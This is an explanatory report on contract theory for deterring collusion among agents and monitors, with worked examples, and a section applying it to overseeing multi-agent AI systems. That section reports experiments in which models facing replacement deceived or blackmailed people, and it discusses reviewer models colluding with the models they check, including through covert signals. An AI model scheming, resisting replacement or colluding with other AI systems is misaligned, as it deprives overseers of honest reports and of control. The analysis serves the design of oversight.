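# Contracts that deter hidden collusion among agents, and their use in overseeing AI systems

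## Principals, agents and side agreements

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay someone for work the payer cannot fully observe. The principal delegates the work, sets the terms and bears the result. An agent does the work and has aims of its own. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets each party's pay based on what the principal can observe; it need not be a legal document. Much of the theory deals with one agent at a time. When there are several agents, or an agent and a monitor (a party hired to observe agents and report to the principal, whom economists usually call a "supervisor"), they may agree among themselves to deceive the principal. For more than forty years, economists have worked on contracts that withstand such agreements. This research now has a second use, because people delegate tasks to AI agents and have other AI agents check the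 work.

### The model with one agent

*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) starts with the example of a website owner who hires a designer through a freelancing platform. If she pays a flat fee, the designer bears all the effort while she gets all the benefit, and she cannot tell how hard the designer tried. The designer's effort is a hidden action, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. A related problem, called hidden type or adverse selection, concerns what an agent knows about itself before the contract is signed, such as its skill or costs.

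Incentive problems require both conflicting objectives and decentralized information (Laffont and Martimort, 2001, *The Theory of Incentives I*). If the owner and the designer have the same objectives, they face only a coordination problem. The owner also avoids an incentive problem when the designer has no private information, because she can then write a contract that dictates every step.

Events run in this order:

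1. The principal offers a contract.
2. The agent accepts or refuses it.
3. An agent that has accepted chooses whether to make an effort, unseen.
4. Effort and luck together produce a result, which both parties see.
5. The principal pays what the contract lays down for that result.

The principal ties pay to the result because the result is all she observes. Suppose the result is either success or failure. Effort costs the agent c, and the chance of success is p₁ with effort and p₀ without it. The contract pays the agent s after a success and f after a failure. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs. Three conditions then limit what the principal can do.

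The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by working as by shirking:

p₁s + (1 − p₁)f − c ≥ p₀s + (1 − p₀)f, which simplifies to (p₁ − p₀)(s − f) ≥ c.

The participation constraint requires that accepting be at least as good as refusing, where refusing is worth 0:

p₁s + (1 − p₁)f − c ≥ 0.

Limited liability puts a floor under pay. The principal cannot fine an agent more than it has been paid or has posted, and if it has posted an amount ℓ, then:

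s ≥ −ℓ and f ≥ −ℓ.

Suppose effort costs 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9, and the agent has posted nothing. The principal sets f = 0, because paying for failure would only weaken the incentive. The smallest bonus for success that satisfies the incentive constraint is then 1/(0.9 − 0.7) = 5. An agent that works earns 4.5 on average and keeps 3.5 after the cost of effort. This 3.5 is its rent, the amount it earns above the least it would accept.

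The agent earns a rent of 3.5 for an effort that costs 1 because success is likely even without the effort. An agent that does nothing still collects 5 seven times in ten, or 3.5 on average, and the principal has to leave a working agent at least as well off. In symbols, the rent is p₀c/(p₁ − p₀). It would vanish if the agent could post a deposit of 3.5 in advance. The principal could then return the deposit and pay 1.5 after a success, and keep the deposit after a failure. Her average outlay would be 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 1, the cost of the effort. A smaller deposit reduces the rent by the amount posted, so an agent that posts 1 earns a rent of 2.5.

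The rent also changes which work gets done. Say that success is worth V more to the principal than failure, so that effort adds 0.2V. If she could see effort she would buy it whenever V is at least 5. Since she cannot, and pays 4.5 for it, she buys it only when V reaches 22.5, and for everything in between she lets the agent shirk and pays nothing. (An agent that dislikes risk brings a further cost. Laffont and Martimort show that such an agent must still carry some risk if it is to work, and the principal has to pay it for doing so.)

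The principal pays less when results reveal more about effort. If an idle agent succeeded only half the time, the bonus would fall to 2.5 and the rent to 1.25. The same logic applies to contracts with many possible results. In the simplest such case, with two effort levels and no deposit, the best contract pays only for the single result that most strongly indicates effort. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example with results worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal, where the best contract pays 3 for the top result and nothing for the middle one. They also warn that some optimal contracts pay an agent less for a better result, and that small errors in the probabilities can undermine optimal contracts. The bonus of 5, for example, depends on the principal knowing the success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 accurately.

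### Side contracts and coalition constraints

A principal who pays the agent a rent of 3.5 has a reason to buy information about the agent's effort. Suppose she hires a monitor who always sees whether the agent worked. The monitor gets a flat fee, and the agent gets 1 if the monitor reports effort and nothing otherwise. The agent's rent drops to zero, so the principal saves money as long as the monitor's fee is below 3.5.

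Neither the agent nor the monitor can gain by cheating alone. An agent that shirks saves 1 and loses 1, and a monitor who lies earns the same fee as one who tells the truth. Theorists conventionally assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, since a slightly larger payment would break the indifference. But the contract fails if the two collude. The agent shirks, the monitor reports effort, the principal pays 1 for nothing, and the pair can split the 1 that the agent saved.

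A side contract is an agreement among agents or monitors, hidden from the principal, about what they will do, report or pay each other. The stake of collusion is the total gain the colluders could share by deviating together, which is 1 here.

To rule such agreements out, a contract must satisfy a condition for groups as well as for individuals. Write Uᵢ(a) for what party i expects to earn, net of its costs, when everyone behaves as in the plan a, and let a* be the plan that the principal intends. The coalition constraint for a group C is that, for every joint deviation a′ by its members while everyone outside C keeps to a*,

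the sum of Uᵢ(a*) over the members of C ≥ the sum of Uᵢ(a′) over the members of C.

For a group of one, this condition reduces to the incentive constraint. It compares sums because colluders can compensate each other, so a member who loses from the plan will still join if the others pay enough. If they cannot transfer anything to each other, the principal only needs to ensure that no joint deviation leaves every member better off. A contract is collusion-proof if no side contract makes its members better off.

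Some contracts need no special design to deter collusion because they give agents nothing to collude about. Suppose two agents have separate bonuses of 5 and their results do not affect each other. They net 3.5 each if both work and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 each if both shirk, so their total is 7 either way. Agents can gain from colluding only where one party's pay depends on what another does or reports, as it does with a monitor, with relative pay (which rises when an agent does well and its peers do badly) and with joint pay (which rises when the whole group does well). Principals link pay in these ways because doing so can provide information or reduce agents' rent, so these benefits tend to come with exposure to collusion.

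### Who colludes, and what holds them to it

Sociologists of organisations distinguished horizontal from vertical cliques well before economists modelled them, and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, adopts their terms. Horizontal cliques join people at the same level, such as the buyers in an auction. Vertical cliques join people at different levels: a foreman and some of his workers, an auctioneer and a favoured bidder, a regulator and the industry it regulates. Both cost the principal money, but a vertical clique also corrupts the evidence she would use to detect the loss, such as the false report of effort in the example above.

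No court will enforce an agreement to cheat a third party, so an agent whom the monitor has falsely cleared could refuse to pay the promised bribe. In most formal models, side contracts are nonetheless binding, sometimes at a known transaction cost. Laffont calls this a static shortcut and says that a fully satisfactory theory of illicit contracts would have to be dynamic and based on reputation. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2023) sketch such a theory in *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion*. In their account, agents and supervisors belong to a close-knit trade, work together for many different customers and see how each side deal turned out, so anyone far-sighted has reason to keep promises and carry out threats.

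In tacit collusion, the parties sign nothing and may never have discussed anything. Each keeps up its part in the joint deviation because of how it expects the others to behave later. Blocking side payments or private messages may therefore stop explicit collusion but not tacit collusion, while removing what the agents stand to gain from colluding works against both.

### The collusion-proofness principle

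The collusion-proofness principle holds that, under certain assumptions, whatever a principal can achieve with a contract that provokes collusion, she can also achieve with one that does not. When those assumptions hold, she can skip most of the work of analyzing every contract together with every side deal it could provoke.

Suppose the principal offers a contract G, and the colluders respond with the side contract S that serves them best. Together, G and S determine what everyone does and what everyone has left after the side payments. If the principal can foresee S, she can write a new contract G′ that builds it in and pays each party directly what it would have ended up with. The colluders can't improve on G′ with a further side contract, because they could have added the same terms to S under G, and then S would not have been their best response. So G′ is collusion-proof, and everyone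 fares as before.

If the agent and the flat-fee monitor split their gain evenly, the built-in version of the flat-fee contract pays them 0.5 each, on top of the monitor's fee, and requires no work. Written out this way, the contract is obviously bad, since the principal could pay nothing and still see success seven times in ten. She can discard it and look for a better one among the contracts that satisfy every coalition constraint. The principle narrows her search, but coalition constraints can rule out contracts she would have liked, and meeting them usually costs her something.

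The argument depends almost entirely on the principal being able to foresee S, which requires strong assumptions. In the main models that Laffont reviews, there are only two colluders, their bargaining power is fixed and known to the principal, and their side contracts are binding. Limiting the colluders to two rules out smaller coalitions within the coalition, which can change the result. Laffont cites Jacques Crémer's work on Groves mechanisms, a family of payment rules for collective decisions under which each person does best by reporting truthfully. Some of these mechanisms withstand every coalition of two, but none withstands both coalitions of two and coalitions of three. The principal must also be free to write the contract that the argument requires. Laffont notes that if she has to treat all agents alike, she can no longer assume that a collusion-proof contract is among her best.

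Models of collusion differ in what happens when one party turns down a side deal. The usual models assume that both parties then act independently, so each joins only if it gains. In those models, it makes no difference to the principal which colluder has more bargaining power. Mookherjee and Tsumagari call this weak collusion. They also study extortion, in which the stronger party can commit to sending a damaging report unless the weaker one agrees. The collusion-proofness principle still holds in their model, but bargaining power now matters to the principal. If the agent has more of it than the supervisor, hiring the supervisor is worthless to the principal, because the supervisor reports whatever suits the agent.

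They find this closer to the evidence. They cite an experiment in India in 2009–10 in which some firms lost the right to choose their own pollution auditors and were assigned auditors at random. Reported pollution went up, and actual pollution, which the researchers checked separately, went down. That result is hard to explain with a model in which bargaining power is irrelevant.

Their model and most of the models Laffont surveys concern hidden information, such as an agent's private costs. The principle is less certain to hold for hidden action, so it needs to be checked case by case. Mookherjee and Tsumagari point to a model by Fahad Khalil and colleagues (2010), with moral hazard and extortion, in which the principle fails.

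Collusion can be hidden from the principal in several ways. She may not see the side contract but know who could sign one and what it would be worth to them, which is the case the collusion-proofness principle was made for. She may see what she pays each party but not what they transfer to one another afterwards. She may also not see the channel through which they communicate. Laffont observes that the older theory tacitly assumed perfect communication between the principal and each agent and none among the agents, and he doubts that any organisation controls communication so well. Finally, she may not know whether her agents can collude at all. This case is the most awkward for the principle, because she then has no single response to build into the contract. A contract that guards against collusion may overpay agents who were never going to collude, and one written for honest agents can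 be exploited by those who do collude.

### Models that work for models

In a typical multi-agent AI system, a person, or a lead model acting for that person, splits a task into subtasks, assigns them to other models, and has further models check the results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economists have already worked out the theory of such systems, because a system with information asymmetry and conflicting goals has a principal-agent problem, whether the principal is a human or a model. These two conditions are Laffont and Martimort's two ingredients under other names.

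The argument for the first condition rests on how the systems are built. Each sub-agent has its own prompt and tools, and comes across material that nobody else automatically receives. To know everything, the principal would have to read every tool call, retrieved document and line of reasoning. A human might spend longer on this than the task itself would have taken, and a model's written reasoning does not reliably match how it reached its answer. A lead model could keep reading for longer, but its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is finite, and models tend to lose track of information in long inputs. Neither a human nor a lead model can read a sub-agent's intentions off its parameters.

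Rauba and colleagues address the objection that better technology will make sub-agents transparent. They reply that access to a model's internal states would not by itself reveal its intent, and that there would be little point in delegating if watching everything took little effort. The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if interpretability research went well.

Their evidence for the second condition comes from experiments, mostly in simulated settings, in which models pursued goals that no one had assigned to them. When a model faced replacement or a clash between its goal and its instructions, it sometimes deceived or blackmailed people. AI researchers call this behaviour scheming, and they describe it using older terms from economics. It is moral hazard when a model works against its principal now and conceals it, and adverse selection when a model behaves well at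 first to win trust that it can use later.

The analogy is less secure here. Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that language models may not be rational maximisers by arguing that developers train them to optimise an objective. But the training objective is not the same as what a deployed model pursues, and their own account of scheming depends on that difference. They also concede that a contract with a language model is ill-defined, and suggest that deploying the model to the public is roughly equivalent to signing one. It is also hard to say what a bonus of 5 would be to a model.

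Their argument also covers only a sub-agent that deceives its principal on its own. If a second model reviews the sub-agent's work, the coalition constraint applies as well, with the reviewer in the place of the flat-fee monitor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, lists collusion among the risks of whole populations of agents and cautions that oversight designed for individual agents may not scale to them. It calls for tools to detect collusion, including through covert signals in ordinary-looking text, and for mechanism design to prevent it.

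An operator of AI agents may lack different information than an employer of people does. She can often log every message her agents exchange, so she knows more about how they communicate than an employer would. But she may not be able to tell from the logs whether two copies of the same model would coordinate without exchanging any messages.

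## Paying agents by joint or relative results

Agents have no reason to collude when each one's bonus depends only on their own results, but principals often tie one agent's pay to another's results. Sometimes a principal has no choice. If two designers build a website together, for example, she may see only the finished site. At other times, she links their pay because she can learn more about who worked by comparing their results.

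### Free-riding in teams

Suppose two partners share their team's earnings. Each can make an effort that costs that partner 1 and adds 1.5 to the earnings, so both efforts are worth making for the team. If they split the earnings equally, each gets back only 0.75 from their own effort, so neither works.

An unequal split doesn't help. The team earns 3 when both partners work and 1.5 when one shirks. A sharing rule based on the total cannot single out the shirker, so to keep both at work it must cut each partner's pay by at least 1 when earnings fall to 1.5. Those cuts add up to at least 2, but the team loses only 1.5. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 and named it moral hazard in teams. In *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) explain that, in general, each agent has to receive the full value of what it adds, so a team of n agents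 would have to pay out its earnings n times over.

Holmström proposed bringing in an outsider, called a budget-breaker, to make up the difference. Suppose the outsider charges each partner a fixed fee of 2 and pays each the team's full earnings. If one partner works, the other nets 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 by working too and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 by shirking, so both work. The outsider takes in 3 in earnings and 4 in fees, pays out 6, and keeps 1. Holmström suggested this may be why firms have outside owners, who often know little about who did what.

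The arrangement fails under limited liability, since each partner must be able to pay the outsider 2 even when the team earns nothing. It also gives the outsider a reason to collude. If one partner shirks, the outsider's profit rises from 1 to 2.5, while that partner loses only 0.5. The outsider could secretly pay that partner 1 to shirk, and both would gain at the expense of the partner who worked.

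Free-riding can be expensive in practice. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* fits a model of hidden action to the payroll records of a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams of workers. The mine earned less than it could have with full information. Incentive problems and free-riding within teams explained two-thirds of the gap, and the simple form of the bonus explained the rest. Even two agents can cost too much to motivate together. In an example from *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022), both agents will work only if each is promised a share equal to the whole reward, so the principal does better to motivate only one.

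Free-riding does less damage when each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. Fleckinger and colleagues show that paying for joint success is then the cheapest contract even if the principal can see each agent's results, so the principal loses nothing by seeing only the team's total.

### How comparison filters out luck

When the principal can see each agent's result, she can use one agent's result as a yardstick for the other's. The example from here on has two agents, each with its own project, and each either works at a cost of 1 or shirks. Fleckinger and colleagues use the same basic set-up, as do Che and Yoo (2001) in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*. The numbers are illustrative and original to this report.

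With chance 0.5, luck makes both agents succeed whatever they do. Otherwise each succeeds independently, with chance 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it shirks. An agent that works therefore succeeds with chance 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and one that shirks succeeds with chance 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. These are the same chances as in the single-agent example, so the individual bonus is again 5 and expected pay is 4.5.

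Much of that money rewards luck. The principal can avoid paying for luck with a relative bonus, which an agent receives only if it succeeds and its peer fails, because a peer's failure proves that the lucky event did not happen. If both agents work, the chance that a given agent is the only one to succeed is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. If that agent shirks while its peer works, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. The bonus must be 1/(0.08 − 0.04) = 25, but the principal pays it so rarely that each agent's expected pay is only 0.08 × 25 = 2.0. Each agent's rent falls from 3.5 to 1.0.

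Fleckinger and colleagues measure how well a result serves as a basis for pay by what they call its incentive efficiency:

I = (chance of the result if the agent works − chance if it shirks) / (chance if it works),

with the peer working throughout. To motivate an effort that costs c by paying only for that result, the principal must spend c/I on average. In the example, I is 0.22 for an agent's own success, 0.5 for success while the peer fails, and just under 0.2 for joint success. Shared luck inflates the chance of joint success, so it reveals the least about effort.

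If the agents' luck were unrelated, all of these results would have the same incentive efficiency, and the principal would gain nothing by linking pay. This follows from Holmström's 1979 informativeness principle, which holds that a contract should use any additional result that carries information about the agent's effort. If the agents are risk-averse, linking their pay in this case does harm, because the principal must pay them to bear the added risk. If good luck for one agent tends to mean bad luck for the other, joint success is the result most informative about effort, and joint pay is the cheapest contract.

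### What agents gain by shirking together

The relative bonus is cheap only if the agents act separately. If both shirk, each one's chance of being the only one to succeed rises from 0.08 to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, because its peer fails more often. Each then nets 0.12 × 25 = 3.0 instead of 1.0, so the stake of collusion, their combined gain, is 4. The principal pays the pair 6 instead of 4 and gets no effort.

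Joint shirking would not last without an agreement. If one agent shirks, the other can work and win the bonus with probability 0.24, netting 5.0 instead of the 3.0 it would get by shirking. Both agents would rather shirk together than work together, but each has a reason to deviate, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

A side contract can remove the temptation to work even if the agents cannot see each other's effort. Suppose they agree that whoever wins the bonus will give half of it to the other. An agent that works while its peer shirks raises the chance that one of them wins from 0.24 to 0.28, but it bears the whole cost of the effort and keeps only half of any bonus. It nets 0.28 × 12.5 − 1 = 2.5, less than the 3.0 it gets if both shirk.

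The principal cannot fix this by raising the relative bonus, because the agents collect it more often when they both shirk than when they both work. This is true only if success is fairly common. If the chances of success without luck were 0.3 for a worker and 0.1 for a shirker, lone successes would be rarer when both agents shirked. A relative bonus of 25 would then withstand every joint deviation, and expected pay would be 2.63, compared with 6.5 under the individual bonus. Fleckinger and colleagues likewise find that pure relative pay can withstand collusion only when success is rare enough.

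A tournament is an extreme form of relative pay, in which the agent with the better result wins a fixed prize. If a coin toss breaks ties, the prize in the main example must be 10, so expected pay is 5 per agent. That is more than the individual bonus costs, but the principal needs to know only who did better, which is often easier to judge than how well each agent did. Collusion is simpler here than under the relative bonus. Each agent wins half the time whether both work or both shirk, so by shirking together they avoid the effort and keep the same expected pay.

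Evidence from a fruit farm suggests that workers collude when they are paid by relative results. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) found that the average worker's productivity rose by 50 per cent when the farm switched from relative to individual pay. According to Fleckinger and colleagues, the researchers attributed the poor performance of relative pay to workers' ability to watch each other and enforce collusion.

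### Joint pay and side contracts

A joint bonus, which the principal pays each agent only if both succeed, gives each agent a reason to want the other to succeed. The chance of joint success is 0.82 if both work, 0.66 if one works and 0.58 if neither does. How large the bonus must be depends on whether the agents can make side contracts.

If they cannot, each agent considers only its own pay. When its peer works, an agent raises its chance of the bonus from 0.66 to 0.82 by working too, so the bonus must be 1/0.16 = 6.25 and expected pay is 5.13. This costs more than the individual bonus because joint success is so often due to luck.

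If the agents can see each other's effort and enforce an agreement about it, they compare working together with shirking together. Working together raises each agent's chance of the bonus by 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24, so a bonus of 1/0.24 = 4.17 is enough and expected pay falls to 3.42. The bonus can be smaller because one agent's effort also raises the other's expected pay. At 4.17, an agent that shirks while its partner works saves 1 but reduces its own expected pay by 0.67 and its partner's by the same amount. It would shirk if it considered only its own payoff, but the pair would lose 1.33 to save 1, so the agents have a reason to sign a side contract that penalises shirking. A penalty of 0.33, payable to the partner, is enough to deter either from shirking alone.

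The table gives what each agent nets, after the cost of any effort, under each contract.

| Contract | Expected pay if both work | Net if both work | Net from shirking while the peer works | Net if both shirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual bonus of 5 | 4.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Relative bonus of 25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Joint bonus of 6.25 | 5.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 3.63 |
| Joint bonus of 4.17 | 3.42 | 2.42 | 2.75 | 2.42 |

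(Indifferent agents work, as before.)

The joint bonus of 6.25 can also fail when the agents cannot coordinate. If one expects the other to shirk, it would get only 3.13 from working, against 3.63 from shirking, so both may shirk even though they would prefer that both work. Winter (2004) proposed solving this by paying identical agents unequally. The principal pays one agent enough that it will work whatever its peer does, and the other, knowing this, works for the ordinary bonus. In the example, the first agent would need a joint bonus of 12.5 and the second 6.25, for a total expected pay of 15.4, whereas two individual bonuses avoid the problem at a cost of 9.0. Unequal pay can also help against free-riding. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, finds that when one agent's effort can substitute for another's, the principal may do best to pay one agent more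 and let it act as a leader who overworks while the rest underwork.

### When the principal does not know whether agents can collude

Each of the cheaper contracts works only if the principal guesses correctly whether the agents can collude. If she offers the relative bonus and they can collude, both shirk and she still pays each of them 3.0. If she offers the joint bonus of 4.17 and they cannot hold each other to an agreement, each does better by shirking, and she pays each of them 2.42 for no effort. She may therefore want a contract that works in both cases.

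Let x be an agent's pay when both agents succeed and y its pay when it succeeds and its peer fails. A failed agent again gets nothing. The contract must satisfy the incentive constraint, in case the agents act separately, and the coalition constraint against joint shirking, in case they collude:

0.16x + 0.04y ≥ 1 (incentive constraint)

0.24x − 0.04y ≥ 1 (coalition constraint).

Adding the two inequalities gives 0.4x ≥ 2, so x must be at least 5. For any x up to 6.25, the smallest y that satisfies the incentive constraint is 25 − 4x, which makes expected pay, 0.82x + 0.08y, equal to 2 + 0.5x. This is 2.0 for the relative bonus, where x is 0, and 5.13 for the joint bonus of 6.25. Since expected pay rises with x, the principal chooses the smallest x allowed, 5, which makes y equal to 5 too. This is the individual bonus, which pays each agent 5 for succeeding, whether or not its peer succeeds,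 and costs 4.5 in expectation. The pair also gains nothing from the remaining joint deviation, in which only one agent shirks.

In the formula, the 0.5 in front of x is the chance of shared luck. The more the principal pays for joint success, the more she spends on lucky events, and the coalition constraint stops her from shifting pay towards lone success. The individual bonus is the cheapest compromise here. But in the variant where success is rare, the relative bonus of 25 costs much less and works whether or not the agents collude.

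She could also use relative pay and risk collusion. Suppose effort is worth G to her and she thinks the agents will collude with probability k. The relative bonus costs her 2.0 per agent if they don't collude, and 3.0 plus the lost G if they do. The average cost is 2 + k(1 + G), which is below 4.5 only if k is less than 2.5/(1 + G). If G is 10, she should give up relative pay once the probability of collusion exceeds about 23 per cent. If G is 100, the threshold is about 2.5 per cent. So when the work matters a great deal to her, she should avoid relative pay even if the chance of collusion is small.

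### When side contracts help the principal

Agents rely on side contracts both to collude against a relative bonus and to cooperate under a joint bonus. In *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, Itoh (1991) argues that whether these contracts hurt or help the principal depends mainly on what the agents can observe about each other.

If the agents see nothing that the principal cannot see, side contracts between them never help her and may hurt her. The agents can then base their agreement only on results, so the collusion-proofness principle applies. Fleckinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that risk-averse agents have a reason to undo relative pay. Each wants insurance against failing while its peer succeeds, so they agree that the winner will compensate the loser, which weakens each agent's incentive to win.

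Agents who can see each other's effort have information that the principal lacks. A side contract lets them use it to punish shirking among themselves, so the principal doesn't need to learn who shirked. Under some conditions, according to Itoh, she doesn't need to hire a supervisor to report on individual performance, and so avoids the risk that the supervisor has aims of its own.

To benefit from this policing, the principal must make agents responsible for each other's results, which means giving up relative pay and its protection against shared luck. Holmström and Milgrom (1990) identified this trade-off in a model with risk-averse agents. As Itoh describes their result, the principal prefers agents who make side contracts if the correlation between the agents' results is below a cut-off level, and agents who do not if it is above.

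The two-agent example also has a cut-off, although its agents are risk-neutral. Suppose the chance of shared luck is σ and the other numbers stay the same. If the agents do not collude, the relative bonus always costs 2.0, because the principal never pays it when the lucky event happens. The joint bonus for agents who police each other costs (0.64 + 0.36σ)/(0.48(1 − σ)), which is 1.33 without shared luck and reaches 2.0 when σ is about 0.24. The principal prefers to have the agents work side by side on joint pay below that point, and to keep them apart on relative pay above it. When σ is 0.5, her best option is relative pay for agents who can't collude, which costs 2.0. If she can't keep them apart, joint pay for agents who police each other costs 3.42, which is still less than the 4.5 she would pay in individual bonuses.

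The principal should therefore choose the pay scheme and the working arrangements together. Agents on relative pay should have little contact, while agents on joint pay should be able to watch each other. Employee performance at Continental Airlines improved after the company introduced collective incentives, and Knez and Simester (2001) attributed the improvement to employees monitoring each other more closely within work groups. An airline cannot enforce private agreements among its staff, but Che and Yoo studied how repeated interaction can substitute for an enforceable contract.

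Itoh acknowledges that if agents see each other's effort and do not collude, the principal could do better by asking them to report on each other than by allowing side contracts. Ma (1988) showed that a suitable reporting scheme can induce full effort without leaving the agents any rent. Itoh replies that such a scheme may not be available, because co-workers can often recognise effort that nobody could define in a formal contract. Once agents can make side contracts, they will also coordinate their reports, so asking for reports gains the principal nothing over letting them cooperate.

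### Where the debate stands

Early work on contracts with several agents emphasized comparison and competition, while recent work has paid more attention to cooperation. According to the survey by Fleckinger and colleagues, joint pay becomes more attractive when agents can exchange side payments, monitor each other or work together repeatedly. The same is true when agents can directly affect each other's work, because joint pay gives them a reason to help their peers and relative pay gives them a reason to sabotage them. Ohio State University's guide *Designing Effective Pay-for-performance Systems for Employees and Suppliers* recommends relative pay only where shared luck has a large effect, teamwork is unimportant, individual measures are clear and agents have little opportunity for sabotage. These conditions should also include little opportunity for collusion.

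Apart from filtering out shared luck, the survey's strongest argument for relative pay is that it keeps the principal honest. A principal who judges results herself may falsely claim that agents failed so that she doesn't have to pay them. In a tournament she owes the same prize whoever wins, so she gains nothing by lying. But if neither side trusts the other, she faces an awkward choice, because agents can easily exploit the tournament by shirking together.

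Agents also care about pay from future employers. Fleckinger and colleagues conclude that these career concerns are a reason to judge agents individually. When talent has a common component, one agent's good results also improve the market's opinion of its peer, so each may leave the effort to the other. Yildirim (2024), in *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns*, argues that collective evaluation can motivate such agents better because it ties their reputations together. Relative evaluation can fail to motivate them because it filters out the shared talent they want to demonstrate, along with luck.

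Kambhampati (2024) challenges individual bonuses more directly, by studying a principal who does not know everything her agents can do. She judges each contract by the worst outcome it could lead to, given the actions she knows about. Kambhampati finds that the best contract by this standard must link the agents' pay, even when their projects are independent. With two agents and two possible results, the best contract is joint pay. The individual bonus of 5 is the safe choice for a principal who knows what effort does and doubts only whether her agents can collude, but it may no longer be safe if she is also unsure what else they might do.

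## Collusion in long relationships, and what replacing partners does

Two agents who shirk together under the relative bonus of 25 are each tempted to betray the other by working. If they work together only once, they need an enforceable side contract to resist that temptation. If they work together for many periods, they can collude tacitly instead, because each can respond to a betrayal by refusing to collude again.

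Economists study such relationships as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice over and over. In the standard version (Wolitzky 2024, *Lectures 5–6*), only the players' information about each other's past actions links one period to the next, and they can use it to reward or punish one another. How much a future punishment matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. It is close to 1 when agents are patient and expect the work to continue.

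### How the threat of ending collusion sustains it

Suppose the two agents can see each other's effort. Both shirk, and they go on shirking as long as neither has worked. If either one works, both work in every period after that. Colluding nets each agent 3.0 a period. An agent that betrays its partner nets 5.0 once and 1.0 a period from then on. Collusion therefore holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

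An agent that betrays its peer gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later period, so betrayal is worthwhile only if the agent discounts the future heavily. The threat is credible because an agent that expects its peer to work has no reason to shirk.

The principal may be able to let the agents see only results, so that they cannot be sure who worked. Suppose they agree to stop colluding as soon as one of them wins the relative bonus. An agent that secretly works raises the chance of this from 0.24 to 0.28 a period. That increase is too small to deter betrayal, even if δ is 1. A more elaborate plan might still sustain collusion, such as one in which the winner owes the loser a favour, but the agents would have to coordinate more closely.

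### How often the principal must replace partners

The principal can also break up the pair. Suppose that in each period, with chance r, she gives each agent a new partner who knows nothing of its past. A betrayed partner can then retaliate only if the pair survives, so each future loss counts for less. The condition for collusion becomes

δ(1 − r) ≥ 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, r must exceed about 0.44 to stop the agents from shirking together. The average partnership would then last little more than two periods.

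The condition is the same whether new partners start colluding at once or never do, because an agent's prospects with a new partner don't depend on how it treated the last one. They would if new partners heard about it. In the close-knit trades that Mookherjee and Tsumagari describe, a new partner can punish an agent for betraying an earlier one, so replacing partners within the trade does little to deter collusion.

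Even this much rotation stops only joint shirking. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, points out that relative pay also gives agents a reason to take turns working. In the example, an agent that works while its peer shirks nets 5.0, and the peer nets 1.0. If they alternate, each averages 3.0, as much as when both shirk. The principal then gets work from one agent each period instead of two, and pays the pair 7 instead of 4.

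Turn-taking needs hardly any enforcement. The agent whose turn it is to work prefers to work, and the other nets 1.0 whether it works or shirks. If the principal raised the bonus to 26, the other agent would gain only 0.04 by working, while waiting for its own turn is worth about 4. Turn-taking would survive whenever δ(1 − r) was above about 0.01, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the principal would have to replace partners in about 99 periods out of 100 to prevent it.

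Replacement also costs money, since newcomers have to learn the job. Taking the cost of one agent's effort as 1, relative pay, when it works, costs 4.0 a period for the pair, compared with 9.0 for two individual bonuses. If the principal breaks up the pair in 45 per cent of periods, the saving of 5.0 a period covers the cost of replacement as long as each break-up costs her less than about 11. If she has to break up the pair almost every period to prevent turn-taking, that limit falls to about 5. Above the limit, she should pay individual bonuses. Glover likewise finds that individual pay can be best in a repeated relationship.

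### Independent auditors and mobile officials

The same reasoning applies to a monitor and the agent it watches. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that long relationships make it easier for a supervisor and an agent to keep implicit promises to each other, so the principal may learn less from a supervisor who has been in place for years. Economists had seen long relationships as an advantage, because they discourage opportunism and because many observations of an agent reveal more about its effort than one does. Tirole objected that, on this view, longer relationships would always be better.

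Those promises seldom involve cash, which would leave evidence. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a quiet workshop and fewer complaints. An official who is lenient with a defence contractor may later get a job there. According to Tirole, people often honour such exchanges because they deal with each other repeatedly.

Tirole uses this argument to explain several institutions. Organisations hire consultants, who deal only briefly with each client, even though consultants are expensive and often have less access to information than insiders. France has corps of senior civil servants who move between organisations and have secure jobs and pay, which makes them fairly independent of the places where they work. Anonymous review at academic journals turns the relationship between author and referee into a single encounter. Tirole presents these cases as casual evidence, and he acknowledges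 that organisations may have other reasons to move people around, such as relieving monotony.

A supervisor also has a long relationship with the principal, which could keep it loyal. Tirole gives two reasons why the supervisor's tie to the agent is often stronger. The agent knows how hard it worked, so it can tell at once whether the supervisor covered for it, while the principal may need years to judge the supervisor's loyalty. People higher up also tend to change jobs more often than those below them. In a prison or a conscript army, however, the people at the bottom usually leave first, so the upper levels are more likely to collude against them. A principal who wants to use rotation should therefore find out which pair expects to stay together longest.

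Tirole warns that independent inspectors are not a complete safeguard, since somebody has to watch them too. Mobility may even encourage collusion, because a job offer from the firm that officials oversee is a more attractive reward when they expect to leave soon.
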